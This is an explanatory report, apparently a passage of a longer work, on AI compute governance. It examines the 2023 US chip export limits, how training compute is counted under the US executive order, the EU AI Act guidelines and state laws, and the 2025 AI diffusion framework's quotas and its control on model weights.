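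BIS also made an error about the transfer rate in the revision. In its reply to the request about the rate, it wrote that it "retains this parameter" in the revised entry, but the entry, which appears later in the same document, does not include it. CSET and Patel and colleagues both read the rule as removing the parameter. An exporter who relied on the reply alone would have thought that chips with slower links could still be exported freely to China.

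### What replaced the interconnect limit

BIS released the revised rule on 17 October 2023. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence regardless of its interconnect bandwidth, so the rule covered the A800 and H800. *All In*, by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, adds that Intel's Gaudi2, which Intel had also released in a reduced version, appeared to fall under the new rule.

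A limit on TPP alone would have left buyers another way around the rule, which was to connect several smaller chips, each with a TPP below 4,800. BIS could have lowered the limit to cover these chips too. CSET thinks that officials probably wanted to lower it to 1,600, but that this alone would have covered discontinued data-centre chips and consumer graphics cards, which they did not want to control. They therefore combined the lower limit with a test of how advanced the chip is.

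That test is performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. A more advanced design or manufacturing process generally fits more operations per second into the same area, and usually does so with less energy, which makes training cheaper. A high density therefore indicates a modern and efficient chip even when the chip is small. For the A100, Rhodium Group gives a die area of 826 square millimetres:

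4,992 ÷ 826 ≈ 6.04

In 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set a performance density limit of 5.92 for smaller chips, about 2% below the density of Nvidia's A100. A chip at or above that limit needs an export licence if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 1,600. The A100 would need a licence whatever its density, because its TPP is over 4,800.

The effect on splitting is easiest to see by dividing an A100 into three equal parts. Each part would have a third of the performance and a third of the area:

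TPP: 4,992 ÷ 3 = 1,664

Die area: 826 ÷ 3 ≈ 275 square millimetres

Performance density: 1,664 ÷ 275 ≈ 6.04

Cutting a chip into smaller pieces reduces its performance and its area in the same proportion, so its performance density does not change. Each piece therefore still needs a licence, even though its total processing performance (TPP) is far below 4,800.

Dividing the A100 into four parts would give each a TPP of 1,248, below the 1,600 limit. However, CSET explains that BIS requires exporters to calculate both figures at the highest level of integration, up to and including a circuit board, so four such chips on one board would again count as 4,992. A seller could still ship the chips separately, but the buyer would need 4,000 of them to match 1,000 A100s, and connecting them all would bring back the delays that concerned BIS.

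Manufacturers might also try to lower the density by making the die larger without adding performance. Patel and colleagues wrote that Nvidia could not fill a chip with blank silicon because the regulation accounts for this. According to CSET, the definition does exclude some area, since it counts only logic dies made with advanced, non-planar transistors and not separate stacks of memory in the same package. But CSET also reports that Kendler told a briefing in November 2023 that the entire area of those logic dies counts, including their caches (small local memories). On that reading, a company could lower a large chip's density by switching off part of it, which reduces its TPP but not its area.

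### The notification tier

Below the main limit, BIS created a middle category, 3A090.b, for chips that it considered less powerful but still usable for training large AI systems by a developer with enough resources. For data-centre chips going to China, the result was as follows:

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
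| 1,600 to below 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Notification |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Notification |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | Below 1.6 | None under this entry |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | Below 3.2 | None under this entry |
| Below 1,600 | Any | None under this entry |

BIS wrote a new licence exception, Notified Advanced Computing, for the notification tier. An exporter with a written purchase order tells BIS about the sale before shipping. BIS and the other export-control agencies then have 25 calendar days to review the sale, after which the exporter learns whether it may use the exception. One notification covers all shipments under the same purchase order. The exception does not allow sales to military users.

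The agencies can refuse an export even though "notification" suggests that the exporter only has to inform the government. CSET preferred the term "expedited license" and observed that nobody outside government knew what standard the agencies would apply. Rhodium Group described the tier as a grey zone in which a chip company also had to consider the risk that BIS would move the limits again after seeing how the industry responded.

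The revision also treated chips differently according to their market. If a company neither designs nor markets a chip for data centres, the chip is exempt from this control below a TPP of 4,800 and eligible for the notification procedure above it. The revision still affected some gaming cards. According to CSET, officials and company lawyers decide which group a chip belongs to by checking for data-centre features, such as a high-bandwidth connector, and looking at how the company advertises the product. The legal test therefore now includes marketing material as well as a chip's specifications.

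BIS also extended the limits beyond China and Macau, where the 2022 rule had applied. The 2023 rule added 43 countries, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, because officials feared that buyers there would pass chips on to China. It also applied to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever they received the chips. According to CSET, BIS had not previously used the location of a buyer's headquarters to prevent evasion in this way.

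Observers thought that the new structure would be much harder to design around. Patel and colleagues wrote that even a completely new design would not help Nvidia, which would have to go back to something like the V100, a chip from 2017. Rhodium Group read the rule as a message to chip companies not to spend time on high-performance products for China. The limits nevertheless left some room. A chip with a TPP of 2,399 on a die as large as the A100's would have a density of:

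2,399 ÷ 826 ≈ 2.9

Under the 2023 rule, a manufacturer could sell a chip with the A100's die area and a total processing performance (TPP) just under 2,400, slightly less than half the A100's. Its performance density, which is TPP divided by die area, would be about 2.9. This is below the threshold of 3.2, so the chip would need neither a licence nor a notification. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 would need a density below 1.6, and therefore a die area of more than 1,500 square millimetres, about 1.8 times that of the A100. The rule set no limit on link speed or memory bandwidth. Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, to stay within the TPP and density limits.

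The density test also covered products that posed little risk, because a small, efficient chip can exceed the density limit even if its total performance is modest. Patel and colleagues were surprised that it covered Nvidia's L4, a small data-centre chip they considered well below the level that even supporters of strict controls wanted to restrict. BIS asked for comments on how to exclude more chips that are of no concern for training large AI systems.

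### Was a year too long?

Critics who say BIS moved slowly point to the sales made before it revised the rule. Reuters reported on the A800 in early November 2022, and the revised rule took effect on 17 November 2023. Patel and colleagues estimate that Nvidia shipped hundreds of thousands of A800s and H800s to China before the revision. They also describe the ban as "long-rumored", so Chinese customers had reason to buy early.

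BIS's own reasoning supports the criticism. When commenters asked for more time to prepare for new rules, the agency answered that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers acquire important chipmaking tools and stockpile parts for supercomputers. The same concern applies to a powerful AI chip that remained on sale for a year. The delay came partly from the dispute between the White House and the Commerce Department, not only from technical uncertainty.

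Rhodium Group took a more favourable view. It considered BIS unusually agile for a regulator because it had recognised the faults in its original limits and revised them substantially within a year. This was fast compared with the replacement of the composite theoretical performance formula in 2006. Chip companies moved faster still. Nvidia put the A800 into production within about two months of the August letter, apparently because it had to change only the links, not the processor.

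### DeepSeek-V3 as later evidence

In December 2024, DeepSeek released V3, a language model it had trained on H800s. The model's technical report describes a cluster of 2,048 chips. The main phase of training took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days, and the complete training took 2.788 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the complete training cost about $5.6 million. DeepSeek stated that this figure excludes earlier research and experiments, so it understates the cost of developing the model.

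V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, the unit of text, often part of a word, that a language model processes. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight for each token, which gives:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about a sixth of the outside estimate for GPT-4. DeepSeek reported that V3 performed comparably to leading closed models of the time.

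One reading is that the interconnect limit made little difference, since a Chinese company had trained a competitive model on chips that Nvidia had modified to comply with the 2022 rule. The training figures partly support this. Dividing the compute by the time the chips spent on the main phase gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, or some 35% of the H800's 16-bit peak. Sastry and colleagues had assumed 30% for H100s with their full interconnect bandwidth. On this view, BIS was right to abandon the condition because it had hardly hindered Nvidia's customers.

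The other reading is that the slower links did reduce performance, and DeepSeek's engineers worked hard to limit the loss. They did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which doubles the chip's peak rate, but the H800s reached only about 17% of that peak. The engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing cores to manage communication. They also wrote software that overlaps calculation with data exchange, and avoided a common way of dividing a model among chips because it requires heavy traffic between them. A less skilled team might have lost much more performance. Supporters of this reading can argue that export controls can be useful without making training impossible, since higher costs and lost engineering time also slow a competitor down.

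However, some of this work dealt with the network between servers, which is separate from the links that Nvidia slowed. Those links connect chips inside a server. DeepSeek put their speed at 160 GB/s and that of the network between servers at 50 GB/s. To limit traffic on that network, its engineers restricted each token to at most four servers. They would have had good reason to do so with H100s too, because the network between servers would still have been slower than the links inside them.

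The evidence therefore favours the first reading on the question BIS faced in 2023. The limit made training harder, but it did not keep capable training hardware out of China. How much harder is unclear without the same training run on H100s for comparison. V3 is weaker evidence about the 2023 limits, since Nvidia could sell H800s to China without a licence until the revision and DeepSeek could still use them afterwards.

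## Counting training compute in the US executive order and the EU AI Act

The chip export limits of 2022 and 2023 are based on how fast a chip can work. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, instead counted the total operations in a training run, and developers that used more than 10²⁶ had to report to the government. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets its main threshold at 10²⁵. Neither text forbids training above its threshold. Both use the count to decide which developers must give the authorities information, and the EU also requires those developers to assess and reduce risks.

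A developer has to reserve chips well before training starts, so it can estimate in advance how many operations training will take. Lawmakers could have used safety test results instead, but those exist only once there is a model to test.

### What the thresholds trigger

The order (Federal Register, 2023) relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. The order directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning large, general models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. The companies had to describe their training plans, say who held the model weights and how they protected them, and report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful.

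Commerce was to define the technical conditions for reporting. Until it did so, the order applied its own:

- more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations to train a model
- more than 10²³ operations for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA
- for a computing cluster, a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, with all the machines in one data centre and network links of over 100 gigabits per second

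The order counts "integer or floating-point" operations, so a developer cannot leave part of the arithmetic out of the count by doing it in whole numbers. The order does not explain why it sets a lower threshold for biological models, but Sastry and colleagues say one of the main limits of compute governance is that some specialised models are dangerous despite needing little compute.

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

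A developer can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) put the burden of proof on the developer and suggest evidence such as benchmark results. The duties continue while the Commission considers the case. A developer cannot argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way of managing risks that still exist. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ if it finds the model's capabilities or impact equivalent.

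With the same assumptions about H100 speed and rental price as in the GPT-4 example in the first section, the thresholds correspond to:

| Operations | Legal use | Time on 10,000 H100s | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | US reporting for biological models; EU indicator of a general-purpose model | 9 hours | $0.5 million |
| 10²⁵ | EU presumption of systemic risk | 39 days | $52 million |
| 10²⁶ | US reporting for other models | 390 days | $520 million |

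The US thresholds for clusters and models are consistent with each other. A cluster with a peak of 10²⁰ operations per second, running at 30% of that peak, would complete 10²⁶ operations in about 39 days. The government would therefore learn of clusters that could complete a reportable training run in weeks.

### Two ways to count

Engineers can estimate training compute from the model or from the hardware, the two methods that OpenAI used in 2018. For a language model that uses all its weights on every token, the estimate from the model is:

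training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters here are, in effect, the model's weights. The 6 comes from the two halves of a training step. In the forward pass, the computer runs a token through the model and does one multiplication and one addition for each weight. In the backward pass, it works out how to adjust the weights, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations per weight. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

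6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU threshold and well under half of the US one.

The estimate from the hardware is:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips sustain on average. One of the Commission's examples is a small language model that took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. The Commission assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and a utilisation of 50%:

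370,000 × 3,600 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP

The formula can overestimate training compute for a model such as DeepSeek-V3, which uses only a small part of its weights for each token. The estimate from its active weights is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Applying the formula to all 671 billion weights would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times the threshold. The Commission avoids this mistake by offering the formula only for "dense" models, which use all their weights for every token. For other models, the developer has to count the operations in a full pass.

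Utilisation is the uncertain number in the hardware method. At the Commission's 50%, V3's main training phase would come to about 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but its chips reached only about 35%. The Commission accepts estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, and here a plausible guess about utilisation would by itself produce an error of about 30%.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommended that developers report both estimates. A large gap between them could then reveal an error or a false declaration. The Commission did not adopt this recommendation. Developers may use any method that meets the error margin, as long as they document their assumptions.

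### What the US order left open

Executive Order 14110 gave the cluster threshold in operations per second without saying how long the numbers should be. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so the number of H100s that reach the threshold depends on the choice:

At 16 bits: 10²⁰ ÷ (990 × 10¹²) ≈ 101,000 chips

At 8 bits: 10²⁰ ÷ (1,980 × 10¹²) ≈ 50,500 chips

An owner of 70,000 H100s could not tell from the text whether it had to report them. If it used the "sparse" speeds that manufacturers advertise, which can be double the standard 8-bit speeds, about 25,000 chips would reach the threshold. The government already had a measure that accounted for bit length, total processing performance (TPP), which BIS had released less than two weeks before Biden signed the order. At 16 bits, 10²⁰ operations per second is an aggregate TPP of 1.6 billion. If the order had set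 its threshold in TPP, the number of H100s needed to reach it would have been nearly the same at 8 bits as at 16.

The reporting provisions for models applied the threshold to the "quantity of computing power" used in training. They did not specify whether a developer should count later fine-tuning, the generation of synthetic training data, abandoned runs or the training of older models whose weights it had merged into the new one.

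BIS first collected the information through a mandatory survey sent out in January 2024. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), published in the Federal Register that September, proposed a permanent system. Companies would notify BIS every quarter of large training runs and clusters, including those planned for the next six months, and answer BIS's questions within 30 days. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. Citing research by Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI models, it said that all or virtually all models in use had been trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

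The proposal counted one multiply-accumulate as two operations, which matches the industry convention and removes a possible factor-of-two discrepancy. It required cluster owners to use speeds "without sparsity". BIS also defined training as any process by which a model learns from data, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so developers had to count work they did after the main run.

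BIS also changed the description of a cluster. It removed the condition that all machines be in a single data centre, so a company could no longer stay below the threshold by linking several sites. It also raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, without giving a reason in the proposal. DeepSeek's servers were connected at 400 gigabits per second (50 gigabytes), which would have met the new condition. A cluster with 200-gigabit links would have fallen outside the rule regardless of how many chips it had. Nvidia had used a similar weakness in the 2022 chip limits.

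The draft still did not specify precision. A "theoretical maximum" suggests the fastest format that a chip can use for training, which would favour the 8-bit figure, but BIS did not say so. It also did not say whether a developer should add separate runs together. The trigger was a "training run" of more than 10²⁶ operations, so a company that trained a model in two stages of 6 × 10²⁵ might have argued that neither stage qualified.

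Public comments could have fixed these kinds of problems before the rule took effect. BIS had published the rule as an ordinary proposal, unlike its interim final rules on chips, and had asked specifically about the thresholds. The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, but President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule. The 10²⁶ figure remained for a few months in a separate BIS control on exports of model weights.

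### How the European Commission defined the count

The EU had time to work on the details because its Act took effect in stages. From September 2024 to June 2025, the Joint Research Centre ran a pool of 15 outside experts, and in April and May 2025 the Commission held a public consultation. The Commission released its guidelines on 18 July, two weeks before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

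The Commission first had to decide which models are general-purpose. The Act defines them by their "significant generality", which a developer cannot look up or measure. The guidelines therefore add an indicator based on training compute of more than 10²³ FLOP and the ability to generate either language or images or video from text. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, the consultation draft had used 10²² FLOP. The Commission explained that its earlier list of example models included several that universities and non-profit groups had trained purely for research, which did not represent the models the Act should cover. The final list has eight models, with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters and training compute of 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

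The tenfold increase still leaves many models in scope. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP and another 126 that might be. Compute alone also does not determine whether a model is general-purpose. A model that only transcribes speech does not qualify, even if it was trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, because it can do only one kind of task. An exceptionally capable model can qualify even if it falls below the indicator. These rules partly address an objection in *GPAI Consultation* by FIZ Karlsruhe, a German research institute, which opposed FLOP as a possible sole criterion and pointed out that the Act lists several criteria for systemic risk.

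For the 10²⁵ threshold, the guidelines tell developers to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. They then apply this principle to particular cases:

| Type of work | Counts towards 10²⁵? |
|---|---|
| Main training run and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including samples the developer threw away | Yes |
| Training older models whose weights the developer merged or used as a starting point | Yes |
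| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Research that contributed only through what staff learned from it | No |
| Training the larger model in distillation, where a new model learns to imitate it | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

The European Commission counts every operation equally regardless of precision, so an 8-bit multiplication adds as much to the total as a 16-bit one. In US export controls, TPP gives the 8-bit operation half the weight. Each method suits its purpose, since TPP is used to compare chips that can work in several formats, while the EU wants to know how much training a model received. But anyone who moves between the two systems has to convert, and a developer using the hardware method has to measure utilisation against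 the peak speed for the format it trained in.

The rule on discarded synthetic data can matter a great deal. Generating text needs only forward passes, at about two operations per weight for each token. Suppose a developer uses a 405-billion-parameter model to write 10 trillion tokens, keeps the best trillion and trains a 70-billion-parameter model on them:

Generating the data: 2 × (405 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

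Training the new model: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP

Generating the synthetic data took about 19 times as much compute as the training, and most of that compute went into text that the developer discarded. Under the guidelines, the total is 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold. If the data were publicly accessible, the total would be 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because a developer may be unable to distinguish it from other public text. That reason is sensible when someone else produced the data, but less convincing when the developer produced and published it.

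Distillation leaves a similar gap, because the compute used to train the larger model doesn't count, although the smaller model inherits some of its abilities. Counting it would also cause problems, because one large model could then put dozens of small ones over the threshold. Erben and colleagues warned that any definition of cumulative compute encourages developers to choose designs that technically comply but defeat its purpose.

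The guidelines don't explicitly mention failed training runs, but their treatment of research suggests that the compute from an abandoned run does not count if the developer keeps only what its engineers learned. If a run crashes and the developer resumes from saved weights, the compute used to produce those weights would count because it went into the final model.

The count also continues after release. The Commission treats everything a developer does to its model, from the start of the main training run onward, as part of the same model's lifecycle. A model released at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore cross the threshold through later updates, so the developer has to keep track of the compute used for them.

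### When a modified model gets a new provider

Many companies fine-tune models that someone else trained. The Act imposes its duties on a model's "provider" but does not say when a company that modifies a model becomes a provider. For models with systemic risk, Out-Law News reported that the Commission's draft guidelines set a fixed threshold, met when a modification used more than a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. The final guidelines instead set the threshold at more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

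Under the first counting formula, training on a given amount of data takes more compute when the model is larger, so the same modification could exceed a fixed limit on a large model but not on a small one. For Llama 3.1 405B, the new limit is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the limit in the draft.

If the company can neither obtain nor estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold: 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP if it does not. A company that modified Llama 3.1 405B would face a much stricter limit if it could not obtain or estimate the compute Meta used to train the model. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the limit at present and calls the rule primarily forward-looking.

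A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified model has it too, and the company takes on the full set of risk duties.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can now be fined for a counting mistake, which during the first year mainly led to correspondence with the Commission. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

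### The case for a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known academic case for the thresholds in 2024. They argued that training compute is currently the most suitable way to identify general-purpose models that deserve regulators' attention, because it correlates with capability and risk, developers can estimate it early, and outsiders can check it. They accepted that it is an imperfect proxy and said regulators should not use it alone to decide what safety measures a developer must take. In their view, crossing a threshold should lead to notification and testing, and the test results should determine what happens next.

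Erben and colleagues, including Heim, add that models trained with more compute generally cost more, so a compute threshold places the burden on companies that can afford it. A start-up that spends $500,000 on training can tell without a lawyer that it is below 10²⁵ FLOP.

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, by contrast called the existing thresholds short-sighted and unlikely to reduce risk in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Her main objection was that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, because better data and training methods let small models overtake much larger ones. One of her examples was Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter model from her lab that outperformed BLOOM, an older model with 176 billion parameters.

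Hooker also questioned how well anyone can predict what a model can do at a given scale. Scaling laws describe a regular relationship between training compute and a model's accuracy at predicting the next token. But regulators are concerned with specific abilities, such as finding flaws in software, and these track next-token accuracy less closely. She recommended thresholds that change with the field and combine compute with other measures of risk.

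The two sides are closer than their conclusions suggest, since Heim and Koessler also wanted regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures. They disagree largely about errors. A filter can tolerate some false alarms, because the developer of a harmless model loses only the time it spends on paperwork and tests. It is much less useful if it misses dangerous models. DeepSeek-V3 is evidence for Hooker, since it competed with the leading models of its time even though its training compute was well below the EU threshold. The Commission could still designate such a model, but it would first have to notice it, which the threshold is meant to make unnecessary.

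Hooker's alternative, an index that combines several measures of risk, needs data from a finished model, and developers and regulators would have to agree on how much weight to give each measure. For decisions made before training, compute remains easier to use than anything she proposed.

### Which way should a threshold move?

Supporters of regular updates disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold. As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach a given level of capability, so a regulator that wants to cover models at that level should lower the threshold. But training runs are also growing, so a regulator that wants to cover only the leading models should raise it. Erben and colleagues estimate that training compute for notable models grew by a factor of four to five a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, a threshold set at the size of the largest run would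 be only a tenth of the largest run about a year and a half later.

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, because the lower threshold would cover too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk. They thought compute worked best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models and suggested reviewing the threshold twice a year. They also gave the option of setting it automatically at a tenth of the largest known training run.

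The guidelines kept the threshold at 10²⁵. The Commission could not have changed it there, because the AI Act requires a delegated act for that, a separate piece of secondary legislation. Engineers can revise an estimate within days, but changing a number in the Act takes a formal procedure with the European Parliament and the member states. The Commission has some flexibility in applying the threshold. It reads "most advanced models" as a moving standard, so a developer whose model has fallen behind the leaders can use that to rebut the presumption.

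### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

The order and the Act were written when most gains in capability came from pre-training, the main training run on a very large body of text. Since late 2024, developers have relied more on reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem and the training software adjusts the weights to favour those that succeed. Developers have also let models use more compute when answering, for example by writing out long chains of reasoning first.

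The EU count includes reinforcement learning, but not the training of auxiliary models that score the attempts. The formula of six operations per parameter per token does not work well here, because the model may generate far more text than it learns from. More seriously, reinforcement learning can add a lot of capability for relatively little compute, which Erben and colleagues acknowledge has weakened the link between pre-training compute and capability.

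The count excludes the compute used when users run the model. A model can solve harder problems if a user pays for longer reasoning, but its training compute stays the same, so a regulator that looks only at training would see no difference.

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which it had released about five months earlier. Epoch attributed this to OpenAI's focus on reinforcement learning and other later stages of training, applied to a smaller model. It expected the decline to be temporary because developers would eventually scale up both these stages and the underlying models. OpenAI had not published figures for either model, so the estimate relied on indirect evidence.

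If Epoch is right, a newer and stronger model can have a lower training compute count than its predecessor. A filter still works if its threshold is well below both models, but it is less reliable if the threshold is near the frontier. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, a regulator could end up examining the older model while the stronger one required no notification. The proposal to raise the EU threshold would therefore reduce the Commission's workload but make the filter more sensitive to such changes in training methods.

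### Revenue as a further test in state laws

After Trump revoked the federal order, US states wrote their own rules for developers of large models. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, keeps the order's threshold of 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. Unlike the order, it expressly counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

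New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature originally passed it in June 2025, covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for their largest models. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the Act closer to California's law, including its $500 million revenue threshold. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois also uses revenue to decide which developers its SB 315 covers.

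Revenue is easier to check than FLOP because it appears in audited accounts and does not depend on numerical precision or on how a developer treats discarded data. A revenue threshold also spares universities and small companies, with no need for a special exemption. But revenue measures a company's ability to pay for compliance and is a poor guide to its models. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sold almost nothing could train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and still avoid California's heaviest duties.

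## The 2025 AI diffusion framework and its control on model weights

By the end of 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had limited the speed of chips sold to China and proposed that developers report very large training runs. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, it extended both ideas to the whole world. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, set quotas in total processing performance (TPP) for most countries, and put the weights of AI models on the control list. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days before that deadline the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

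BIS had aimed its earlier controls at small quantities because it believed China's military could use even a few advanced chips. It was now concerned about large quantities anywhere, because a cluster big enough to train a leading model could serve China from a third country. BIS cited public reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries abroad.

### Three groups of countries

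Eighteen allies, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could receive chips without a licence if the buyer and its parent company were based in the United States or one of the eighteen. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo stayed under the existing near-ban. All other countries, from India to Switzerland, fell into a middle group, where buyers had several routes:

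| Route | Who shared the limit | Limit in TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-volume exception | One buyer, per calendar year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licence | Licensed buyers in one country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Ordinary licence, if the government had an agreement with Washington | Licensed buyers in one country, 2025–2027 | Up to 1,580 million | 100,000 |
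| National validated end user | One approved data-centre operator in one country | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| Universal validated end user | One approved operator based in the United States or an ally | 7% of the operator's own total in any one country, 25% in all of them | Depends on the operator |

A validated end user is a company that BIS has vetted in advance, so exporters can supply it without a separate licence each time. Chips sold to these operators or under the low-volume exception did not count towards the national cap. An American cloud company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have put 70,000 of them in Brazil, more than Brazil's whole cap for ordinary licences. It would also have had to keep at least half its computing power in the United States. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security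 and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet on the rule, described the aim as strengthening allied leadership "while keeping frontier training at home".

In return for these allowances, operators had to report their chips to BIS twice a year, cut ties with Chinese military bodies and remove certain Chinese equipment from their supply chains. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the regulation in a database of AI laws, also includes physical requirements, such as server rooms without windows. Applicants for national status had to explain how they would prove that the chips had not left the country.

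### Which numbers came from engineering

BIS evidently derived the TPP limits from round numbers of chips. The H100's TPP is about 15,825 if its speed is taken as 989 trillion operations per second. Dividing the quarterly limits for national operators by that figure gives 40,000, 60,000, 80,000 and so on up to 320,000, with no remainder. Writing the limits in TPP kept them meaningful as chips improved. If a country bought chips twice as fast as the H100, its cap would cover 25,000 of them instead of 50,000 H100s.

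BIS said it based the schedule for national operators on the size and expected growth of the clusters needed to train the largest models. It aimed to keep each operator about 12 months behind those clusters. The limit triples between early 2025 and early 2026, then grows by a factor of 2.7 over the next year. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of leading models was growing by a factor of four to five a year. At that rate, an operator at its limit would have fallen further behind than BIS intended, unless part of that growth came from longer training runs.

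BIS also had a technical reason for the size of the low-volume exception, which it wanted well below what a leading model requires. At 30% of peak speed, 1,700 H100s would need more than six years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold BIS used for model weights. The national cap left much less margin, because a single buyer that obtained and linked all 50,000 H100s could have reached 10²⁶ in about 78 days. BIS expected the cap to allow "any AI models short of the frontier". That expectation made sense only if many buyers shared the cap or the frontier soon moved well past 10²⁶.

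A less noticed change addressed two factors that the 2023 chip limits had left out. For chips in the notification tier going to China, BIS now asked exporters to state the memory bandwidth, and told reviewers to check whether it exceeded 1,000 gigabytes per second and whether the chips were going into a cluster.

Diplomacy explains other parts of the framework better. Every country in the middle group received the same cap, so India's was no larger than Iceland's. BIS said it chose the 18 allies for their safeguards against diversion and for an environment in which companies would use AI to advance shared security interests, but it published no measurements of either. Ten of the 18 belong to the European Union. The other 17 member states, including Poland and Portugal, were in the middle group, even though goods move freely within the EU's single market. A government could double its cap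 by signing an agreement that covered export controls, technology security and clean energy, although clean energy has no bearing on chip smuggling.

BIS also had trouble turning an engineering quantity into something it could administer. It defined the national cap as an "installed base", meaning the computing power present in the country, but planned to track it by adding up the licences it had granted. Chips that were lost, damaged, relocated or resold no longer counted. Excluding broken chips is reasonable, but a stolen or resold chip may still be running, possibly in China, and excluding it would have made room under the cap for a replacement.

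### What the control on weights covered

The framework added ECCN 4E091 to the control list. The E marks the technology group, which also includes blueprints and technical know-how. The entry covered the weights of closed models (those whose weights are not published) trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. BIS counted the operations used in fine-tuning but not those used to collect and curate training data.

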